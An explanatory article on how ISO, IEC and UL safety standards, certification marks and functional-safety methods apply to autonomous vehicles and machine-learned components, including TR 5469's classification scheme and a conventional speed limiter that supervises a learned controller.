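# ISO and UL safety standards and their application to autonomous AI systems

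## What are ISO and UL, and what does a standard or a safety mark establish?

A safety standard is a published document that sets out what a manufacturer must do, and what evidence it must produce, to claim that a product is acceptably safe. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish international safety standards, often jointly. UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, is a group of American organisations that write standards and test products against them. UL has been marking electrical goods for more than 120 years, and its mark now goes on about 22 billion products a year (Brady, 2026, *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*).

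Most of the methods in these standards date from a time when engineers specified in advance everything a machine would do. ISO, IEC and UL have since begun to publish documents on self-driving vehicles, components that learn from data, and AI products in general. It is still unclear how far the older methods apply to such systems, and the question is hard to discuss without knowing what a standard, a certificate and a mark each establish.

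### Hazards, risks and safety functions

In safety standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the mains wiring, heating plate or near-boiling water in a drip coffee maker. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment, such as a shock, a scald or a kitchen fire. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a small scald that happens often and a house fire that almost never happens may both deserve an engineer's attention.

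Some of the protection in a coffee maker is passive, like the insulation around the wires. Other protection requires the machine to act, as when a sensor detects that the plate is too hot and a chip cuts the current. This is a safety function, which is a function intended to bring the system to a safe state or keep it there. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software safety functions working correctly. A bug in the cut-off code is therefore a functional safety problem, even if the plate never overheats. Good insulation makes the coffee maker safer but doesn't change its functional safety.

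UL has a standard for this kind of code, UL 1998. ULSE's *Software in Programmable Components* (2013) gives its scope as non-networked embedded software that performs safety-related functions and whose failure could lead to fire, electric shock or injury. The cut-off code fits that description, and the code that runs the clock presumably does not. However, the scope covers only non-networked software, and many coffee makers can now be controlled from a phone. UL Solutions' *Testing Programmable Components and Safety Systems* lists neural processing units, chips built to run neural networks, among the parts the company examines, but examining such a chip is different from examining what a network running on it has learned.

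### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO and IEC are federations of national bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. These bodies nominate experts to write drafts in working groups, then vote on the drafts. Since 5 October 2026 both organisations have followed a single rulebook, which ISO (2026) announced to its members in May.

Under that rulebook, the ISO/IEC (2026) Directives, a committee first votes on whether to take up the subject. Two thirds of the participating members who vote must agree, and at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must promise to provide experts. A working group then prepares a draft, and the committee's members normally get eight weeks to comment on it. The draft then goes to every national body for a twelve-week vote. If the committee makes technical changes as a result, it can send out a final draft for six more weeks of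 voting. A project has 36 months to reach approval, and a full standard can get one extension of up to a year.

A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second condition is often harder to meet. If twenty participating members vote and nobody else does, a 14 to 6 result satisfies the two-thirds rule but still fails, because 30% of the votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

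Before any of this voting, the committee's chair has to judge that the members have reached consensus. Consensus here means general agreement and the "absence of sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair must hear objectors and try in good faith to resolve their objections, but they have no veto. An International Standard is therefore good evidence that a large majority of national delegations were willing to accept the text, but whether following it prevents accidents is a separate, empirical question.

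### Four kinds of document

An International Standard has gone through that procedure, but some other documents with an ISO or IEC number have not. A Technical Specification is for a subject that is still developing, or one on which the members could not agree on a full standard. It can contain requirements and needs a two-thirds vote of the participating members, but it can skip the twelve-week vote of all national bodies.

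A Publicly Available Specification responds to an urgent market need. It too can contain requirements, but publishing it takes only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. After six years at most, the committee must turn it into another type of document or let it lapse. ISO's short guide to its publications describes this type as representing "broader consensus" than a Technical Specification. That seems inconsistent with its lower voting threshold, which is probably the better indicator of consensus.

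A Technical Report also needs only a simple majority, and it is purely informative. The Directives forbid it to contain "requirements, recommendations or permissions", so a company's claim to conform to one is meaningless.

These differences matter for AI because much of the newest material is in the lighter categories. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, is a Publicly Available Specification from December 2024, so it can last in its present form until about the end of 2030. ISO (2024) already lists it as due for revision. ISO/IEC (2024) published ISO/IEC TS 8200, on keeping AI systems controllable, as a Technical Specification in April 2024.

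### The two ULs

A non-profit and a listed company both use the name UL. In 2012 Underwriters Laboratories moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which sells testing, inspection and certification. Its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and its annual revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in 2025, according to UL Solutions (2026). The standards come from a non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). A third organisation, UL Research Institutes, does research. ULSE's fields range from household appliances and smoke alarms to "autonomous products", according to *UL Standards & Engagement Adherence to the World Trade Organization Principles* (2026).

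ULSE also works by consensus, but its technical committee members vote as individuals, whereas at ISO countries vote. ULSE sorts the members by interest: producers, their supply chain, testing and standards organisations, regulators, other government bodies, consumers, commercial users, and a general category for academics and consultants. Under the procedures that ULSE (2025) follows, no single interest may hold more than half of the seats, and ULSE aims for no more than a third. A proposal passes if a majority of the committee returns a ballot and two thirds of those voting approve it. The public can also comment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved these procedures, which are meant to stop one industry from writing its own rules. They do not guarantee a seat for everyone affected, because ULSE does not require a member from every category, including consumers.

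UL Solutions also writes its own documents, called Outlines of Investigation, which carry UL numbers and look much like standards. According to UL's *Product Glossary*, the company owns their content, and they do not go through the consensus process. UL Solutions uses them to assess new technologies that have no UL standard yet. Its chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, told Brady that the company's engineers and scientists begin the work by asking customers about their concerns, then add others that customers should have.

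UL 4600, on self-driving vehicles, and UL 3115, on AI-based products, have similar names but were developed very differently. A balanced committee voted on UL 4600. UL Solutions wrote UL 3115 itself, without a vote by anyone outside the company, published it on 31 October 2025 and sells certification against it. The criteria may still be good, and a company can write them faster than a committee can.

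### What the mark on a coffee maker means

Conformity assessment is the general name for checking that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Suppose a manufacturer wants a UL Mark for its coffee maker. UL's catalogue *What's New* lists the relevant standard, UL 1082. The manufacturer sends samples to a laboratory for testing, which means putting them through the procedures in the standard. If the samples pass, the next step is certification, in which a certification body declares that the product meets the standard and lets the manufacturer use the mark.

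UL (2023) describes the next step, surveillance. A field engineer visits the factory, checks that the manufacturer keeps proper records and calibrates its instruments, and randomly samples goods that carry the mark or are about to. The engineer documents anything that does not conform in a variation notice. Random sampling makes sense for coffee makers because units of one model are nearly identical, so testing a dozen is informative about the rest. It is less clear what a factory visit reveals about a product whose software changes after the sale.

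Accreditors assess whether the bodies that test and certify products are competent to do so, but they do not retest the products. For example, UL Solutions' *UL Certification Bodies* lists CERE, which certifies power-generating equipment. A Spanish and an American accreditor have each assessed CERE both as a laboratory, under the standard ISO/IEC 17025, and as a product certifier, under ISO/IEC 17065.

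According to UL (2014), the mark means that UL tested representative samples of the product and found that they complied with the applicable standard. This is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't establish that a particular coffee maker is safe, since UL probably never handled that machine. The tests covered the hazards that the committee had thought of when it wrote the standard, under conditions that it considered realistic. The mark doesn't cover how long the machine will last or whether its phone app leaks data, unless a standard in the certificate does. The mark may also be fake. UL counted thousands of seizures of counterfeit goods between 1995 and 2014, which kept millions of falsely marked products from reaching consumers.

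Some standards let a maker assess its own product, even where the stakes are high. UL 4600 is one of them, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a page last updated in 2021 by a principal contributor to the standard who also sat on its voting committee. The standard calls for an independent assessor, but that person may work for the developer. The developer need not show its technical evidence to any outsider, and it owes UL no fee for an assessment. People inside a company understand the system better than an outside assessor does, but they also have more reason to want it to pass. An outside assessor is more detached, though the company under assessment usually pays for the work.

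A certificate may also cover an organisation rather than a product. The coffee maker's manufacturer might hold one for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. This means an auditor has examined how the company runs its processes, but may not have tested a coffee maker. ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* makes the same distinction, with ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation and UL 3115 for the individual product. The claim "our AI is ISO certified" leaves unclear whether the organisation or the product was certified.

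### The main standards

Most of these texts cost money. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of TS 8200 and 227 for the 172 pages of PAS 8800, so much public discussion relies on abstracts, previews and old drafts. The edition year also matters, because committees revise their standards and a certificate against one edition does not carry over to the next. For example, the second edition of IEC 61508, the basic standard on functional safety, dates from 2010, and the draft of a new software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), completed its enquiry vote in May 2025.

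| Standard | Type | Edition | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | International Standard | 2010 | Functional safety of electronic and programmable systems in any industry |
| ISO 26262 | International Standard | 2018 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | International Standard | 2022 | Hazards from vehicle functions that fall short although nothing has broken |
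| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly Available Specification | December 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical Report | 2024 | Use of AI in and around safety functions |
| UL 4600 | UL consensus standard | 2023 | The safety argument for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products |
| ISO 13849-1 | International Standard | 2023 | Safety-related parts of machine controls |
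| ISO 13850 | International Standard | 2015 | Emergency stops on machines |
| ISO 10218 | International Standard | 2025 | Industrial robots |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical Specification | April 2024 | Controllability of automated AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Standard (management system) | 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI |
| UL 1998 | UL consensus standard | December 2013 | Safety-related software embedded in products |
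| UL 3115 | Outline of Investigation | October 2025 | Safety of AI-based products |

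## How do the standards decide how safe is safe enough?

The main safety standards give the designer a procedure for finding and reducing risks, plus numerical targets for the safety functions that the procedure calls for. They set no limit on how many injuries a machine may cause. How much risk may remain afterward is a judgment, and vehicle standards define that judgment in different ways.

### The risk-assessment loop

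ISO 12100 is the basic standard for machinery, and committees base the standards for particular machines on it. The current edition dates from 2010, and Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces it unchanged. A designer who follows ISO 12100 takes five steps in order: set the limits of the machine, identify its hazards, estimate the risk from each one, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. A band saw for cutting meat, which the standard mentions in passing, can serve as an example.

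The limits cover who will use the saw, where, for how long and on what. They include the intended use and any misuse the designer can reasonably foresee, such as a butcher clearing a jam with the blade still running because stopping it takes too long. ISO 12100 treats such shortcuts as ordinary human behaviour, along with reflexes, lapses of concentration and pressure to keep the machine going. The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the saw's life, from transport to scrapping, during both normal operation and malfunctions. The designer assumes that any hazard will eventually hurt someone unless someone deals with it.

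To estimate a risk, the designer judges the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether they could get out of the way. A meat saw, for example, can take off a finger, the butcher's hands are near the blade all day, and an accident happens too fast for anyone to pull back. The designer must consider the worst foreseeable injury as well as the most likely one, even if the worst is improbable. Many of these estimates are qualitative because useful data are often lacking. Under the standard, the designer should not treat a clean accident record as a sign of low risk.

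The designer reduces risk in a fixed order. The first step is to remove or shrink the hazard by changing the machine itself, for example with an automatic feed that keeps hands away from the blade. If that isn't practicable or isn't enough, the designer adds a guard or protective device, such as a cover with a switch that stops the blade when someone opens it. Warnings, instructions and training come last, and they may not replace a design change or a guard. Design changes come first because a hazard that no longer exists can't hurt anyone, whereas guards fail, workers bypass them and people don't read manuals. After each measure, the designer estimates the risk again and checks for new hazards, such as an automatic feed that could crush fingers. The designer must also ask whether workers will have a motive to bypass the guard, which they probably will if it slows them down.

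Under the 2010 edition, the designer may stop this loop when the hazards are gone or the risks are at "the lowest practicable level", provided that other conditions are met, such as adequate warnings about the remaining risk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the second edition, changes this to "a tolerable level", meaning one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and with the law as a minimum. The draft's objective is still the greatest practicable risk reduction, so the change may make little difference in practice. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue page still listed the new edition as a draft, with voting closed.

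ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the technical report on AI in safety functions, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, but what counts as tolerable depends on the current state of the art rather than on social values. These two bases can lead to different judgments, because the public may refuse a risk that no engineer knows how to reduce, or tolerate one that engineers could reduce easily.

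The draft of ISO 12100 would also require designers to consider limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train it, and to count its "unintended self-evolving behaviour" among the possible causes of a malfunction.

### How dependable a safety function must be

The switch on the saw's cover protects people only if the sensor, wiring and control chip all work when the cover opens. Functional safety deals with whether these parts can be relied on to do so. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) explains how an ISO 12100 risk assessment leads to an integrity level, which is a grade for how dependable such a function must be and is higher for bigger risks.

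IEC 61508 has four grades, called safety integrity levels or SILs, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that each grade has two sets of figures, and that how often the safety function has to act determines which set applies. A household smoke alarm may wait for years, so the standard limits the probability that it fails when there is a fire. That probability must be below 1 in 10 for SIL 1, 1 in 100 for SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. These figures apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

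Someone must first decide how often an accident would be tolerable. The required safety integrity level (SIL) then follows from that frequency and how often the danger arises, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes. Suppose a chemical plant overheats once in ten years, and its owner and regulator can tolerate one explosion in 2,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail at most once in 200 overheatings, which corresponds to SIL 2.

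ISO 13849, the standard for machine controls, has five performance levels (PLs), from a to e, and expresses failure rates only per hour. The designer determines the required level by asking whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person could avoid the harm. For the meat saw, the injury would be serious, exposure is frequent, and the person could hardly avoid the harm, so the required level is PL e, the strictest. A standard written specifically for meat saws would take precedence. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Its numerical targets cover only random hardware failures.

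| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | ISO 26262 hardware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b | – |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c | – |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d | – |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e | ASIL B and C: below 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – | ASIL D: below 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. ASIL A has no numerical target, and the one for ASIL B is only a recommendation. Grades in the same row aren't interchangeable, since each standard attaches its own design and development requirements to its grades.

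The SIL figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks, according to the glossary of itemis, a software company. Software doesn't wear out, but a bug is present in every copy of a program and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and only a change to the design or the process behind it removes it. IEC 61508 therefore attaches requirements for the development process to each SIL, such as reviews, tests and coding rules. When a company claims SIL 3 for a program, it normally means that the developers followed the methods for SIL 3, not that anyone measured fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation.

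### What happens to an ASIL without a driver

Under ISO 26262, engineers assign an ASIL by rating each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for injuries that are likely to kill. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that make up more than 10% of a car's operating time. Controllability is the share of drivers or other people on the road who could avert the harm. C1 means at least 99%, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means less than 90%.

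A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level, which depends on the sum of their digits. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the maker's ordinary quality management is enough.

A fault that makes a car speed up unexpectedly in town traffic could kill a pedestrian (S3), and cars spend much of their time in town (E4). If practically any driver would stop the car by braking (C1), the digits add up to 8 and the level is B. Without a driver, severity and exposure stay the same, but nobody is there to brake. Controllability therefore worsens to C3, the sum rises to 10 and the level becomes D. The target for random hardware failures becomes ten times stricter, and the development requirements also become stricter.

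So the driver had been doing part of the safety work without appearing in the design. Removing the driver doesn't always make a hazard C3. A pedestrian can sometimes jump aside, and a separate automatic brake could take over the driver's job, though that brake would then have to be dependable too. Some hazards are already rated D with a driver on board, such as a sudden swerve at speed that nobody could correct. D is the highest rating, so these hazards keep it when the driver is removed.

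### How much testing would prove it

For the failure rates in the table, running the system until its rate is clear would take too long to be a practical alternative for a maker.

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without such a failure is e^(−λt). For a tester who has seen no failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a system with rate λ would run without a dangerous failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3, so the test has to last about 3/λ hours. IEC (2000) gives the same rule in the seventh part of IEC 61508's first edition, along with 4.6/λ for 99% confidence.

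Showing a rate below 1 in 10 million hours, the least demanding end of SIL 3 and PL e, takes about 30 million hours of testing without a failure. One unit would need some 3,400 years. A thousand units could do it in about three years and five months, but the product might be obsolete by then. SIL 4 takes at least ten times as long. The rule also explains the warning in ISO 12100 about clean accident records. If a saw has run for 3,000 hours without hurting anyone, its owner still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of one injury per 1,000 hours.

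Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

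Driverless fleets now reach 275 million miles, but that distance is enough to show that their death rate is below the human rate only if nobody dies. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company needs data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

IEC's rule also holds only if the test conditions match those in real operation, the failure rate stays constant and the testers can detect every failure. Driverless cars don't meet these conditions well, because their operators change the software and extend the service to new cities and kinds of road. Some of the miles therefore come from older software or easier streets. Miles driven with older software still provide evidence about the current version, but the formula can't determine how much. Crashes and minor injuries are much more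 common than deaths, so it takes far less driving to establish their rates.

### Competing definitions of safe

A company that knew its cars' failure rates exactly would still need a criterion for whether those rates were low enough. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, examine the criteria now in use. William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was a principal contributor to UL 4600, so he has a stake in that standard's definition of safety.

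ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". The standard's other definitions narrow this by limiting harm to injury to people and hazards to those caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 keeps the same criterion but adds hazards from functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the specification has a gap or the sensors are inadequate for the task. Neither standard requires carmakers to add up the risks from separate hazards. In practice, according to Koopman and Widen, carmakers list the hazards, reduce each one until its risk is no longer unreasonable, and then call the vehicle safe.

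One of their objections is that this approach misses harm that no single hazard accounts for. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, though nobody could definitively show that any of them had caused an injury. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because it cannot determine how to proceed has avoided a crash and arguably done what its designers intended, but it may be blocking a fire engine. Vehicles have also stopped in large groups, in one case because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile phone network.

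Koopman and Widen's other main objection is that ISO 21448 presumes the risk is already reasonable on the day the vehicle goes on sale, even though it provides for finding new hazards later. This may be unrealistic if much of the danger comes from many different events that are each very rare. For example, a robotaxi ran into the back of a bus with a joint in the middle because its software had tracked the front half and ignored the rear. Others drove into wet concrete or dragged fallen power lines down the street. A developer can fix each of these problems after it happens, but probably would not have foreseen them all before release.

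These incidents are anecdotes, and Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make all the same kinds of mistakes, so the incidents don't establish that robotaxis are more dangerous than other cars. They are better evidence that the definitions leave out losses that firefighters and residents care about. A defender of ISO 26262 might reply that "societal moral concepts" can cover a blocked fire engine. Koopman and Widen answer that a company trying to comply cheaply has a strong incentive to read the definition narrowly. That seems right to me about the incentive, but it doesn't show how often companies read the definition that way.

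Positive risk balance is the criterion that an automated vehicle should cause less harm overall than human drivers do. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 alongside other conditions. Koopman and Widen report that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise both made it the main theme of their public case for safety.

There is a strong case for judging self-driving cars against human drivers. The comparison concerns the outcome most people care about and yields a number that outsiders can check. It also takes into account the people who die in ordinary cars while a developer works towards a stricter standard. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and David Groves modelled many possible futures and found that allowing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver usually saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

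Koopman and Widen first object to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk drivers and old cars, while robotaxis mostly work in selected cities. ISO 12100 similarly allows a designer to compare the risks of two machines only if their uses, hazards and operating conditions are comparable. Even a saw for meat and a saw for wood need separate assessments. Better statistics can correct much of this problem, for instance by comparing robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets.

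Statistics can't resolve the objection about who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject this technology even though its overall balance is positive. They see a milder form of the problem in San Francisco, where 11 of the 74 incidents occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. A supporter of the criterion could require a positive balance for pedestrians, passengers and other groups separately, but would then need enough data on each group.

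A good average safety record also doesn't excuse particular behaviour. In one case, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle that has just hit someone shouldn't move until it has located them, whatever its overall record. American regulation already works somewhat like this. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, looks for specific defects and patterns of crashes, and historically it has not weighed them against a vehicle's net benefit. One recall concerned a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

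UL 4600 uses a third criterion, acceptable risk for the whole item, meaning the vehicle and its supporting systems. The standard highly recommends adding up the risks. Suppose a car has 200 separate hazards, each of which kills someone once in 100 million hours. Each hazard looks negligible alone, but together they kill someone every 500,000 hours. Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers works out to one death in about 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour, so this car would be about seven times as deadly. UL 4600 also counts injuries to animals and damage to property and the environment.

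However, the developer decides what total is acceptable and sets it out in the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives the developer latitude. A developer could adopt positive risk balance or something stricter as its threshold, but the definition alone doesn't rule out a lax threshold.

Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. These could include absence of unreasonable risk, positive risk balance, limits on the risk to particular groups, and a duty to obey traffic law. They therefore disagree with supporters of positive risk balance mainly about whether it is sufficient. The disagreement matters in practice because following a constraint can lead to more deaths. Suppose a study found that rolling through empty junctions prevented more rear-end collisions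 than it caused other crashes. Koopman and Widen would still want the car to stop, and they concede that such constraints might reduce net safety.

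## Why do machine-learned functions not fit classical functional safety, and what do ISO and IEC propose?

IEC 61508 requires software development methods suited to code that people write from a specification. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so some of those methods barely apply to it.

### What the software standards take for granted

Under Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, developers write down the software's safety requirements, design an architecture and its modules, write the code, test the modules separately and then together, and validate the result against the requirements. The draft new edition that IEC circulated in 2025 keeps this sequence.

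A driverless warehouse truck might have to brake whenever a person is less than two metres away and the truck is moving faster than a crawl. In conventional software, this rule is a sentence in the specification, a few lines of code and a handful of tests. A reviewer can trace the sentence to the code and tests, and back again. The team can also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The techniques in IEC 61508-3 include running every statement, taking every branch and, most strictly, showing that each condition (here distance and speed) can change the outcome by itself. If someone changes two metres to three, the team works out which modules are affected and retests them. The other modules should behave as before.

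UL 1998 makes similar assumptions about simpler products. The manufacturer first analyses the risks, then analyses and tests the code that addresses them, and controls later changes to that code. For example, the code that shuts off an overheating coffee maker contains a temperature that an engineer chose and an examiner can read.

### What changes with a trained network

Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, describes five ways machine learning conflicts with these assumptions.

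A machine-learned function has no specification written in advance. The training data and the formula that scores the network's errors during training take its place. To specify a function that detects every pedestrian on a road, someone would have to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. Developers collect pictures instead, so a reviewer has no individual requirements to trace. This problem is sometimes less severe than it sounds, because existing standards for safety sensors break person detection into measurable requirements, such as how many pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. Those requirements apply whatever technology is inside the sensor.

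Developers of machine-learned functions also cannot separate one protection from another. In ordinary software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks so that they don't interfere, and test each one alone. But adding pictures of crouching people to a neural network's training set may make the network better at detecting them and worse at something else.

Test coverage is also much less informative for deep networks. A deep network typically has no branching statements, so it runs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image. Testing it on one photograph can execute almost all of the code but reveal very little about how the network will handle another.

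The fourth problem is unpredictability. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, but its inputs vary so much that engineers have to describe its performance statistically. Changes to an image too small for a person to see can produce a very different output.

Finally, operating conditions drift away from the training data. A new camera or a change of season alters the inputs. The correct output can also change, for example when a factory speeds up a machine after a network has learned how close workers may safely come to it. Nobody has changed the code in either case, so the usual procedure for software changes may never start.

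These problems affect only parts of an AI system. Annex A of TR 5469 reviews each technique in IEC 61508-3 and finds most of them applicable to AI elements. Coding rules, for example, still work for the libraries that run a network, but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. The problems are mainly in the learned parameters. If engineers set the parameters by hand, or can check them after training, the existing standards may be enough even though the product contains "AI".

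### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI along two axes, and offers the classification as an example rather than a rule. One axis, the usage level, reflects how directly the AI can affect safety. In the warehouse truck, a network that triggers emergency braking would be at level A1, and one that only helps diagnose faults in the braking system would be at A2. Level B covers AI that engineers use while developing the braking system. A learned speed controller outside the braking system would be at level C if it affects how often the brakes must intervene. A route planner that cannot interfere with the brakes would be at level D.

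A technology's class reflects how far developers can meet existing functional safety standards when using it. With Class I technology, they can meet the standards fully. With Class II, they can't, but they can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. With Class III, developers have no known methods for achieving that reduction. One component can contain technologies of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries under a deep network may be Class I while the network is Class II or III.

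| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
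| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
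| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows learning only during development. A network that keeps learning in use is acceptable only at level D, where isolation provides the protection and the class does not matter.

The line between Class II and Class III is the weak point because it depends on whether developers can find adequate methods, not on the type of algorithm, and TR 5469 sets no threshold for adequacy. Both worked examples in its Annex B involve deep networks with direct control over a safety function, and both are placed in Class II because a list of methods is available for each desired property. A manufacturer that has already built its network has an incentive to place it in Class II too. The text is also somewhat inconsistent about Class III. According to the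 table, Class III has no adequate methods, but clause 10 suggests using statistical evidence to justify Class III technology.

### The three stages, applied to a warehouse robot

For Class II, developers have to work out the additional requirements. TR 5469 proposes that they do this using its three-stage realization principle, whose stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing inputs to generate outputs. For each stage, developers list the properties they want, break these into specific topics, choose methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria. An overall argument then has to connect those criteria to a general one, such as positive risk balance.

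Annex B of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition includes the example of a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses images from the robot's cameras to estimate the distance to each point in the image. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. Only the network and its distance estimates need the new treatment, because existing standards cover the rest.

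The desired properties include robustness, meaning that dirt or ageing hardware shouldn't disrupt the results, and verifiability, meaning that engineers can assess how well the network performs. To make the output stage verifiable, developers have to define what counts as a correct distance estimate and the range of inputs they will evaluate. They then measure errors in single pixels, whole images, sequences and the full data set, and relate the results to the existing standards for safety sensors. They also have to decide in advance when to stop testing, so that they can't just stop once the results look good.

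This gives an assessor much more to examine than a single accuracy score. However, the example includes no required accuracy for the distances or minimum number of images, so two competent teams could follow it and accept very different networks.

Under TR 5469, the test data should cover every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis and all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk. The dataset should be large and diverse enough, and the network's results should stay stable under variations that a person would regard as unimportant. Covering every combination of circumstances is usually unrealistic, so Annex C suggests pair-wise coverage for applications with middle-level requirements. If a team varies lighting, posture, clothing and floor colour, with three values for each, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every possible pair of values.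 Those nine include only a third of the possible triples, so they might miss a failure that occurs only with crouching people in dark clothes under dim light. For higher requirements, the annex suggests stricter coverage, such as triples.

### A learned speed controller behind a fixed limiter

Clause 10 of TR 5469 starts from the old engineering principle that a system that tolerates a component's failure is better than one that relies only on improving the component. One way to apply this principle is to add a supervisor, a separate function that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. If the supervisor is conventional software, engineers can verify it with existing methods.

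Suppose a network chooses the warehouse truck's speed to save time and energy. A conventional laser scanner measures the distance d to the nearest object ahead. The truck takes τ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, so from speed v it needs vτ + v²/(2a) metres to stop. That distance must not exceed d, which gives a maximum speed of

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², the speed limit is 3 m/s when 3.75 metres are clear, 2 m/s when 2 metres are clear and 1 m/s when 0.75 metres are clear. With 2 metres clear, the limiter reduces a network output of 2.5 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves an output of 1.5 m/s unchanged.

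The calculation doesn't include the network. Even if the network produced random numbers, the truck would stop before reaching a stationary object, provided the scanner, limiter and brakes worked. The network's mistakes would cause delays, and engineers would have to prove the safety of parts they already know how to assess. TR 5469 treats this kind of separation as a way of moving the AI from the safety function to level C.

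At level C the AI can still affect safety by changing how often the protection is needed. If a learned controller makes the chemical plant overheat once a year instead of once in ten years, the plant will have about ten times as many explosions with the same emergency shutdown system.

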